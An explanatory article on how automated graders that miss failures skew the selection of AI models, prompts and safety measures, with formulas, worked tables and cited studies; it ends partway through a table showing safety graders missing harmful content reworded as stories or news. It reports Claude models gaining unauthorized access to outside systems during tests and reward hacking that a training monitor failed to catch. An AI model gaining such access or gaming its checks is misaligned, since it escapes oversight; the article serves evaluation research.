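# How automated graders that miss failures distort the choice between AI models, prompts and checkpoints

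## What an automated count of AI failures measures

Companies that develop AI models often have to choose between versions that differ only slightly, such as two checkpoints (saved states of one model at different points in its training), several wordings of the same instruction, or a model with and without a new safety measure. A common method is to run each version, or candidate, on a large set of conversations and have another AI model, the grader (many papers say "judge"), read the transcripts and flag the responses that went wrong. The company keeps the candidate with the fewest flagged responses, and this candidate is the winner. A failure is a transcript that shows the unwanted behaviour, whether or not the grader flags it.

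Suppose a company runs a chatbot that sometimes tells customers it has finished a task when it has not. The company writes five system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and tries each one on 100,000 conversations. An automated grader reads all 500,000 transcripts and flags those in which it finds such a false claim. It flags 131 transcripts for the first prompt, 118 for the second, 80 for the third, 104 for the fourth and 122 for the fifth. The company ships the third prompt because it has the fewest flags. That prompt's flagged rate, the share of its transcripts that the grader flagged, is 0.08%. The company wanted to know the true failure rate, the share of transcripts that are failures, but it cannot observe that rate directly.

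Reading all half million transcripts would settle the matter, but at one minute each, that would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Reading a random sample helps less when failures are rare. If one transcript in 1,000 is a failure, a sample of 1,000 contains one failure on average. To distinguish a prompt that fails 100 times per 100,000 transcripts from one that fails 130 times, people would need to read roughly 200,000 transcripts from each, by the usual standards of statistical testing.

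Developers use AI even to search for serious incidents. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The agents found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

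### How such counts enter real decisions

OpenAI's method for forecasting the behaviour of an unreleased model resembles the example of the five prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model answer instead. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then label each new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from inventing tool results to encouraging harmful emotional dependency. Most are rare. After GPT-5.4 was released, the same graders flagged unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses, disallowed sexual content in about 110, and fabricated facts, the most frequent category, in about 322.

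According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company has already used what it learned from these simulations to inform mitigations and deployment decisions. OpenAI uses the method alongside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and other tests, so the count is one of several inputs to a release decision.

Anthropic's counterpart is Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, leads the candidate through simulated scenarios and another scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic reports using it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 scenarios with two different auditors, which gave 362 transcripts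 per model, and had three graders score every transcript. Each model gets an average score instead of a count of flags, but the score serves the same purpose. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour. Anthropic made such a comparison when it introduced Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 as the other candidates.

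### Misses, false alarms and the flagged rate

Suppose someone read all 100,000 transcripts from the third prompt and sorted them by whether each contained a failure and whether the grader flagged it.

| | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 60 | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 20 (false alarms) | 99,880 | 99,900 |
| Total | 80 | 99,920 | 100,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is a failure that the grader does not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is an acceptable transcript that it does flag. Recall, which medical statistics calls sensitivity, is the share of true failures that the grader flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are true failures, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The two have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. A company can check precision in an afternoon by reading the 80 flagged transcripts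 in the left-hand column of the table. Recall is harder to check because it depends on the top row, which includes 40 failures that lie among the 99,920 unflagged transcripts. A person reading those at random would find about one failure in every 2,500.

(A "positive" here is always a failure. Several papers on grading use the word for a correct answer, which turns all of these terms around.)

A short equation connects the count to the truth. Write *p* for the true failure rate, *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate (the share of acceptable transcripts that the grader flags) and *q* for the flagged rate. Every flagged transcript is either a failure that the grader caught or an acceptable transcript that it flagged by mistake, so

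*q* = *r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*).

In the table, *p* is 0.001, *r* is 0.6 and *f* is about 0.0002, which gives 0.0006 + 0.0002 = 0.0008, the 80 flags per 100,000. The relation is an old one from the study of imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it, with different letters, as the starting point for correcting AI graders' verdicts.

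The equation has three unknowns on its right-hand side, so the flag count alone does not determine the true failure rate. A prompt that fails twice as often, 200 times per 100,000, would also get 80 flags if the grader caught 30% of its failures and again raised 20 false alarms. If *r* and *f* are the same for every candidate, and *r* is larger than *f*, the candidate with the lowest true failure rate still has the lowest flagged rate, apart from random variation in the sample. If recall differs between candidates, choosing the lowest count also favours those whose failures the grader misses.

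The equation also implies that false alarms are rare when the flagged rate is very low, because *q* can never be smaller than *f*·(1 − *p*). For GPT-5.4 and self-harm, 3.7 flags per 100,000 responses leave room for at most about four false alarms per 100,000. A low flagged rate doesn't limit misses in the same way. If all of those flags were correct, the true rate would be about 4 per 100,000 with a recall of 90% and about 12 with a recall of 30%, and we can't tell from the count alone which is right.

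### Why high agreement can hide low recall

Checking how often a grader agrees with human labels on a sample of transcripts works reasonably well for common failures but not for rare ones. When one transcript in 1,000 is a failure, a grader that never flags anything agrees with careful human readers on 99.9% of transcripts, even though its recall is zero.

In the notation above, and taking the human labels as the truth,

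agreement = 1 − (1 − *r*)·*p* − *f*·(1 − *p*).

The formula multiplies recall by *p*, which is very small, so recall has little effect on agreement. If a grader raises no false alarms, increasing its recall from zero to 100% raises agreement only from 99.9% to 100%. The grader in the table, which catches 60 of the 100 failures, reaches 99.94%. Agreement can even rank a worse grader above a better one. A grader that caught 90 of the 100 failures but raised 150 false alarms would agree with people on 99.84% of transcripts, slightly less than the grader that flags nothing. It would still be the better grader for a company that wants to know how often its chatbot misleads customers, because people could read all 240 transcripts it flagged.

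A modest validation sample may contain too few failures to measure a grader's recall. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains a failure and people label 1,000 drawn at random, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no failures and can't be used to estimate recall. If it contains one failure, the estimate can only be 0% or 100%.

### Two kinds of error

A count can be wrong because of which transcripts were sampled or because of how the grader reads them. Grading more transcripts reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors in how the grader reads them.

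The first source of error is chance. Another 100,000 conversations with the company's chatbot would have produced a somewhat different count. For rare events the typical swing is about the square root of the count, so 80 flags could easily have been 71 or 89. At 3.7 expected flags the swing is about two, or half the count. At still lower rates, the count is often zero. OpenAI does not expect its simulation, at the size it used, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. More data reduces this kind of error, but halving the relative swing takes four times as many conversations.

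The second is systematic error in the grader. A grader may overlook a passage on one run that it would catch on another, but it can also have blind spots, which are kinds of failure it misses systematically. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of the monitor that scans the model's training. Staff gave the monitor known examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and it caught most of them. It did not reliably catch some cases in which the model did only the graded part of the task, or one in which the model gave a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it.

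Collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of error. If the company in the example ran its third prompt on a million conversations, the flagged rate would settle very near 80 per 100,000, give or take about three, while the true rate stayed at 100. This is why Chen and colleagues treat the grader's verdicts as biased measurements and check them against a smaller calibration set of transcripts that people have also labelled.

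Williams and colleagues treat sampling error and missed detections separately in one test, which asked whether any new kind of misbehaviour had appeared in GPT-5.4's traffic. They sampled about 700,000 conversations and calculated that a new kind occurring at least 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations had at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in the sample. For missed detections, they explicitly assume that their audit has perfect recall for any new kind that appears at least ten times. The conclusion depends on that assumption, and they acknowledge that their evidence for it is thin. The evidence is mainly one fairly common behaviour that the audit would have found in GPT-5.1 before release.

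The comparison of forecasts with later traffic has a similar limit. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, which is a good result for events this rare and is evidence that the simulated conversations resemble the live ones. But the same graders counted the failures in both. If they missed half of all failures both before and after release, the forecasts would match the later counts just as well.

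Chance error also leads people who choose by these counts to expect too much of the option they pick. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a person who takes estimates at face value and picks the best-looking option should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They named this the optimizer's curse, and it happens because an option is more likely to look best when luck has helped it.

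The option with the fewest counted failures looks best, so the winner's curse makes it look safer than it is. Suppose each of the five system prompts averaged 100 failures per 100,000 and the grader was perfect. If the counts varied independently, each would typically vary by about ten in either direction, and the lowest of the five would average about 88, so the company would announce a 12% improvement that did not exist.

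The optimizer's curse grows with the number of candidates. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, and ranked the methods by benchmark scores, some of which came from AI graders. They note that their best score is the highest of roughly 150 and therefore "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". They also tested the ten top-ranked methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and all ten still beat the untrained model, so luck does not account for the whole gain. The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to measure the winner again on new data, which the company with the five prompts could do by running its winning prompt on 100,000 new conversations. If it used the same grader, though, the new count would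 miss the same kinds of failure.

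## Why the lowest count favours a candidate whose failures are missed

Suppose the company with the chatbot now compares four models, A, B, C and D, on 100,000 conversations each. Staff read every transcript that the grader flags and discard the false alarms, so each remaining flag marks a real failure. The table also gives the true number of failures, which the company does not know.

| Candidate | True failures | Flagged failures | Recall |
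|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| C | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| D | 90 | 81 | 90% |

The company picks B, which has 60 flags, 17% fewer than C's 72. But B has the most failures of the four candidates, 50% more than C.

Rereading the flagged transcripts would not expose the mistake, because all 60 of B's flags are correct and the other 60 failures are among the 99,940 transcripts that nobody has read. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a real case of high precision alongside low recall. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and nearly all the postings it labelled remote really were. But it missed 55% of the remote postings, and the ones it missed paid more than the ones it caught. An analysis using these labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

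The difference between B's flags and C's has two parts. With *p* for the true failure rate and *r* for recall, as before,

*q*_B − *q*_C = *r*_C·(*p*_B − *p*_C) + *p*_B·(*r*_B − *r*_C).

Per 100,000 transcripts, the first part is 0.9 × 40 = 36, the number of flags B's 40 extra failures would have added if the grader caught B's failures as often as C's. The second part is 120 × (−0.4) = −48, the change from the grader catching a smaller share of B's failures. The sum is −12, so B gets 12 fewer flags than C and looks better. A candidate with more failures wins whenever the ratio of the two recalls is larger than the ratio of the two failure rates. The grader's recall is 1.8 times as high on C as on B, so B could have had 143 failures to C's 80 and still won.

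Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, which means that a test makes errors at different rates in the groups a study compares. Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, simulated vaccine studies in which the laboratory test missed some infections. When the test caught 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the median odds ratio (the odds of infection with the vaccine divided by the odds without it) was 9% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was. When they swapped the two detection rates, the ratio was 4% too low. These errors are modest because the detection rates differ by only five percentage points, while the recalls for B and C differ by 40.

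A much smaller gap in the grader's error rates can reverse a comparison if the candidates are close. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a product change that raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The AI judge passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and it rejects 95% of bad answers from both. The judge's pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points, and a team that relied on it would reject a real improvement. In this example, the two versions differ in their rate of false alarms (good answers rejected), but the same algebra applies to misses.

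### Equal recall and unequal false alarms

Low recall does not spoil the ranking if it is equally low for every candidate. When people have removed the false alarms, *q* = *r*·*p* for each candidate, and if *r* is the same for both,

*q*_A / *q*_B = (*r*·*p*_A) / (*r*·*p*_B) = *p*_A / *p*_B.

A grader that caught only 30% of each model's failures would give A, B, C and D about 30, 36, 24 and 27 flags, and the company would correctly choose C. The actual grader catches 75% of all the failures in the table but leads the company to choose B. Variation in recall between candidates matters more for the choice than average recall does. Average recall still matters for estimating how often the winner fails, and when it is low, there are fewer flags to compare, so chance accounts for more of the differences.

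In simulations by Eusebi and colleagues, the median odds ratio was only 1% to 3% too high when sensitivity was equal and there were no false positives, which agrees with the algebra. Schultzberg shows that if a judge is equally accurate on both versions, and better than chance, its errors shrink every measured difference by the same factor without changing its direction. But a company can't assume that recall is equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a comparison in which a judge's accuracy differed so much between two models that applying the same correction to both favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

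False alarms cause a different problem when nobody removes them. If failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more flags than the real failures do. Suppose two candidates have 50 and 100 failures per 100,000 transcripts, and the grader has a recall of 80% on both. If it also raises 300 false alarms on the first and 200 on the second, the totals are 340 flags (40 + 300) and 280 flags (80 + 200). The second candidate is chosen for its lower count, although it has twice as many failures. Selection then favours candidates that set off fewer false alarms, for example because the grader rarely mistakes their style of answer for a failure.

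Equal numbers of false alarms would not reverse this ranking, but they would hide most of the difference. With 200 false alarms for each candidate, the totals would be 240 and 280, and a candidate that fails half as often would look only 14% better. Eusebi and colleagues found a related effect when they simulated a test that wrongly reported an infection in 1% of healthy people. The median odds ratio was 8% to 38% too high, because infections were less common among vaccinated people and the false positives inflated that group's count by a larger proportion.

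Crayton (2026) measured this kind of distortion in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, a study of unsupported claims. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and follow-up prompts put the models under different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer marked the responses that made specific claims about the invented subject. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.916, which most researchers would consider good. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, but the sample had only 48 responses per prompt, so these differences could be due to chance.

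Crayton's second test is stronger because it compares prompts on the same 300 pairs of question and model. By the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing certainty in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. By a separate AI rater's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The scorer's increase was 7 points larger (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other contrasts had the same direction under both sets of labels. The AI rater may also have made errors, so the test shows that the size of a contrast depended on the labeller but is weaker evidence about which labeller was right.

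### How the winner's apparent gain divides

The table of four models shows that selection can go badly wrong, but not how much of a typical winner's low count comes from missed failures. A simple model gives a rough answer. Once people have removed the false alarms, *q* = *p*·*r*, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *q* = log *p* + log *r*.

The candidate with the lowest value of this sum has the lowest flag count. A candidate can get a low sum from a low failure rate or from low recall, and whichever varies more between candidates affects the result more.

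Assume that log *p* and log *r* are independent of each other and roughly follow a normal distribution across candidates, with standard deviations σ_p and σ_r. The standard deviation of log *q* is then σ_q = √(σ_p² + σ_r²). If *m* is the number of standard deviations by which the lowest of *k* values is expected to fall below the average, the winner's log *q* is *m*·σ_q below that of a typical candidate. For normal variables, this gap divides in proportion to the variances:

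- the part that comes from a lower failure rate is *m*·σ_p² / σ_q,
- the part that comes from lower recall is *m*·σ_r² / σ_q.

In an invented example, σ_p is 0.3 and σ_r is 0.4. One standard deviation below typical is then about 26% lower for a candidate's failure rate and about 33% lower for the grader's recall on a candidate. The combined standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives *m* as 1.77 for 16 candidates.

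The winner's log *q* is therefore 1.77 × 0.5 = 0.885 below typical, so its flagged rate is about 0.41 times the typical rate. The difference in failure rate accounts for 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of this gap in logarithms, and the difference in recall accounts for the other 64%. The winner's true failure rate is thus about 0.73 times the typical rate, and its recall is about 0.57 times the typical recall. A company that assumed the grader caught the same share of failures for every candidate would report a 59% reduction in failures when the true reduction was 27%.

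The next table repeats the calculation for graders whose recall varies by different amounts, again with 16 candidates and σ_p = 0.3. It gives the winner's figures as multiples of the typical candidate's.

| σ_r | Flagged rate | True failure rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

As a grader's recall varies more between candidates, the winner's flagged rate falls but its true failure rate rises. A company that tried several graders and preferred the one showing the largest improvement would therefore tend to choose one with inconsistent recall.

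Trying more candidates increases both parts of the gap in the same proportion. With four candidates instead of 16, *m* is about 1.03, the winner's true failure rate is 0.83 times the typical rate, and the grader's recall on the winner's failures is 0.72. On average, the winner of 16 candidates truly fails less often than the winner of four, but the grader also misses a larger share of its failures.

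Researchers who train models against an automatic score call the same arithmetic regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. When a candidate is selected for its high score, quality and noise on average contribute to its lead over the mean score in proportion to their variances.

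Under the model, choosing with a perfect grader would lower log *p* by *m*·σ_p, and choosing with the imperfect one lowers it by *m*·σ_p²/σ_q, so the company obtains a fraction σ_p/σ_q of the possible improvement. This fraction equals the correlation between log *p* and log *q*, which is 0.6 in the illustration. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a fraction of this kind for a judge that chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge obtained 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, which are the responses it had to choose between. Many tied scores reduced the gain further. The paper studied single responses and general quality, so the 21% does not estimate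 the fraction obtained when choosing between models by their rare failures.

### Where the simple model fails

Recall cannot exceed 1, so a normal distribution for log *r* can only be an approximation. If typical recall is 0.6 and σ_r = 0.4, one standard deviation above typical is about 0.9, and two is 1.34, which is impossible. The real distribution of log *r* must therefore be compressed at the top, but it has no lower limit, because a grader can miss nearly all of one candidate's failures. Very low flag counts come from these low values of recall.

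The shape of that lower end can matter more than the standard deviation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the measure's errors. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure further can make the true outcome worse. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the failures of each of 15 candidates, but only 10% of the failures of a sixteenth, which fails mostly in a way the grader cannot see. The sixteenth will have the lowest count unless it fails at least eight times as often as the best of the others, so its count is almost no evidence of whether it is safe.

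The independence assumption matters just as much. Under it, the winner fails less often than a typical candidate on average, but by less than the count suggests. B was worse than every alternative because, among the four models, recall was lower where failures were more common. If log *p* and log *r* have correlation ρ, the winner's log *p* is expected to be below the typical value by *m*·(σ_p² + ρ·σ_p·σ_r)/σ_q, where σ_q now also includes the correlation. When ρ is below −σ_p/σ_r, this gap is negative and the winner is expected to fail *more* than a typical candidate. With σ_p = 0.3 and σ_r = 0.4, the threshold is −0.75. For the four models, the correlation is about −0.9 and the threshold is about −0.6.

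So variation in recall alone makes a company overestimate its improvement. But under this model, the lowest count is expected to favour a worse-than-typical candidate only if recall also tends to fall steeply enough as failures rise. Whether it does in practice has to be measured, and the answer may differ between a set of models from different companies and a set of prompts for one model.

### A mitigation that removes the obvious failures

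A grader's recall can change between two versions of the same model even if the grader stays the same and nobody tries to fool it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures per 100,000 transcripts, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. The grader catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so it flags 72 + 4 = 76 of the 100 failures, a recall of 76%.

The company then adds a safety measure that removes 70 of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones. The grader flags nine of the ten remaining obvious failures and still flags four of the 20 subtle ones. The number of flags falls by 83%, from 76 to 13, while the number of failures falls by 70%, from 100 to 30. Recall drops from 76% to 43%, although the grader catches each kind of failure at the same rate as before. If the company divided the new count by the old recall, it would estimate about 17 failures (13/0.76) when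 there are 30.

The company would be right to prefer this measure to doing nothing. The grader's error matters when the company compares this measure with another. Suppose a second safety measure removes 75% of each kind of failure, leaving 20 obvious and five subtle ones. The grader flags 18 of the obvious failures and one of the subtle ones, 19 in total. The company would choose the first measure, with 13 flags and 30 failures, over the second, with 19 flags and 25 failures. A third measure that removed only the 20 subtle failures would look almost useless, because flags would fall by just 5%, from 76 to 72, even though failures would fall by 20%.

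Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define it as variation in a test's performance between settings, and note that a test developed in a high-risk population typically has lower sensitivity in a low-risk one. One cause is that mild cases are harder to detect. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* describes how the sensitivity of biopsies for a stomach infection also depends on the severity of the disease and on the patients' other conditions.

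An AI grader's recall measured before a mitigation may not hold after it. A company could carefully measure recall on the original chatbot, find a respectable 76%, and still choose the wrong safety measure. In this example, recall and the failure rate fall together, so they are positively correlated. Choosing the candidate with the lowest failure count then still tends to find real improvements but exaggerate their size.

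### More conversations reduce chance error but not grader error

The derivation above treated the flagged rates as exact. With a finite number of conversations, chance adds a third term to log *q*. Its variance is roughly one divided by the number of flags. At 80 flags this is about 0.0125, which is small compared with the 0.09 and 0.16 in the illustration. At eight flags it is about 0.125, and chance would account for a third of the winner's apparent gain. Collecting more conversations shrinks this variance toward zero but does not change the other two variances.

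Hu and Tang measured the effect of chance alone, in experiments where a language model improved its own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and some mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The system scored these on a small selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Fixed rules compared each answer with a known correct one, so there was no AI grader that could miss an error. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items that the system never used for selection.

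The main study's design and hypotheses were written down before the first run. It used selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 items, with eight runs of each size in four combinations of model and task. The examples of mistakes came from separate items, so the size of the selection set changed only the measurement. When the system always kept the best-scoring version, its final score on 16 selection items was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the selection score in runs with 16 items rose by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

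The larger selection set led to a better instruction on TREC, where going from 16 to 256 items raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 14.0 to 20.4 for one with 7 billion. On GSM8K, where no method gained more than about three points, Hu and Tang found no reliable increase. Noise therefore damaged the reported score in every setting, but the choice of instruction only in some. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a new version did not beat keeping the best one.

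They found the same pattern in two existing tools for improving prompts. GEPA uses a language model to rewrite an instruction based on its failures, then returns the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation items, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a version that was 0.9 points worse. With 256 items, the reported and real gains differed by at most three points. In longer runs with 16 items, GEPA overstated the gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. When it started from an instruction it had already improved, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

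MIPROv2, which searches a fixed set of proposed instructions, overstated its gains by less. On Banking77 with 16 validation items, it returned versions that were 1.6 points worse than the original instruction, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. That is an overstatement of 6.6 points, compared with 2.4 with 256 items, a difference that could be due to chance. On TREC, MIPROv2 chose better with the larger validation set, with a real gain of 11.4 points instead of 5.8.

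Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse explains the direction of these errors. It is worst when many candidates are close together, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. Hu and Tang correct for it by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 fresh items. This removed the average overstatement, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. They studied short instructions and fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply to a choice between frontier models.

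Fresh items work in these experiments because the answer key is correct. With an AI grader, fresh transcripts remove only the chance error. Zrnic and Fithian's correction has the same limit because it estimates the winner's expected *measured* score. For a count of flagged failures, that score is *r*·*p*, which still depends on the grader's recall, *r*.

A larger sample can make the wrong choice more certain. Farahat notes that ten times as many labels cut the standard error by two thirds but leave the bias unchanged, so the confidence interval narrows around a wrong number. In 200 samples redrawn from the job postings, each as large as the original, the usual 95% interval never contained the correct value. If models B and C have expected counts of 60 and 72 in 100,000 conversations each, and the counts vary independently, B has the lower count in about 85% of repeated tests. With a million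 conversations each, B has the lower count more than 99.9% of the time, although it fails 50% more often than C.

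## Why a grader misses more failures from some candidates than from others

In the earlier example of a safety measure, the grader caught obvious failures more often than subtle ones, so its recall fell when the measure removed only obvious ones. Recall can differ between candidates for the same reason, because they fail in different ways. Write *w*_k for the share of a candidate's failures that are of kind *k*, and *r*_k for the share of those failures that the grader catches. The grader's recall on that candidate is then

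*r* = *w*_1·*r*_1 + *w*_2·*r*_2 + …

Recall can also differ when the mix of failures is the same, if the grader is more lenient towards one candidate's way of writing.

The rate and mix of failures vary a lot between current models. The graders in *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts that involve risks to children, flagged 2.3% of responses from Claude Fable 5 and 58.0% from GPT-5.4. Most of the flagged responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro declined the request but then gave usable help. Most from Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Kimi K2 Thinking contained ready-made material such as scripts or code. Those from Claude Fable 5 were concentrated in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance on AI. These are only the failures that the graders flagged, so the true mix could be different.

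### Failures that the rubric has no category for

Graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of points to score. If a kind of failure fits none of the points, the grader may have nowhere to record it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case from a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms it. The test conversations came from a program that picked scenarios at random for one Singapore coffee brand. Each conversation was in English or Mandarin and had five to nine customer messages.

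A language model graded every conversation pass or fail on three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate then passed or failed the whole conversation. To find out what this system missed, people read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls. They recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred across several conversations, scenarios or languages.

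In one batch the reviewers found nine such patterns, and the automated system had caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate had passed all 100, so its recall was 0% (95% confidence interval 0% to 14%). In a third batch, which followed a round of repairs, a review found 147 suspected problems, and a second check, designed to refute them, confirmed 85. Several were old bugs that had come back, and the gate had again not reported them.

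Half of the 30 patterns across all batches were of types the rubric did not cover. In eight of these, the agent lost track of the cart, a quantity or something the customer had referred to. Three involved safeguards such as the confirmation step, two involved recovering from an earlier problem, and two involved safety issues such as allergens.

The judge left a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described trouble with the cart or the confirmation step. In 113 of those 114 cases, the judge gave the low score to brand voice, the loosest of its three categories. None of the 125 notes led to a failed conversation, because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent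 had not responded. It passed all 144 in which the agent responded and the judge left a note.

The recall that matters for choosing a winner therefore depends on the rubric and the rule that turns scores into flags, as well as on the model that reads the transcripts. With this gate, a company could have replaced the judge with a much stronger model and still counted no quality failures. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and failing conversations that score low, but they have not tested how much this would improve recall.

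It may recover less than the 125 notes suggest, because many of the notes could have been false alarms. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%), while the judge left notes in 57% of conversations. Seven of the eight disagreements between the two people were real defects that one of them had overlooked, but those misses are too few to explain the difference.

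### Failures spread over several turns

Some failures are invisible in any single reply. In one test scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To tell whether the agent handled this safely, a grader has to compare the allergy with the items the customer added earlier. In another scenario, the customer asks for the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then says to confirm the order. The grader has to work out which offer the customer is accepting and whether the agent changed the price in between.

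Zhang and colleagues report that the judge caught fewer failures the more of the conversation it needed to consider. It did moderately well on invented statistics and replies in the wrong language, did poorly on items the agent wrongly believed were in the cart, and almost never caught the agent losing track of an earlier offer. These are ratings for groups of defects, not measured recalls. They are also hard to reconcile with the judge's notes, most of which were about the cart and the confirmation step, the kind of problem the judge supposedly could not detect. The evidence that the rubric and the gate lost information is stronger than the evidence that the model could not follow a long conversation.

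The study's recall figures are also rough. They come from one company's agent, one brand, and one judge with one rubric. One batch's figure is a share of recurring patterns and the other's is a share of individual defects, so the 22% and the 0% should not be averaged. Judging by the conversation numbers, the second batch also includes the first. Only one analyst reviewed the batch with 23 defects. The program that generated the conversations was designed to include many multi-turn scenarios, so the gate would probably catch a larger share of the problems in real traffic.

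The study examined one agent and did not compare candidates. But the formula above implies that if a new version of the agent made fewer mistakes within single replies and more with the cart, a grader like this one would score it higher, whether or not customers were better off.

### Tone and format

Two candidates can also make the same mistake in different words. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether wording alone affects whether a grader misses a failure. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had kept the harmful content.

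Four openly available safety graders judged all the versions. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each grader missed.

| Grader | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

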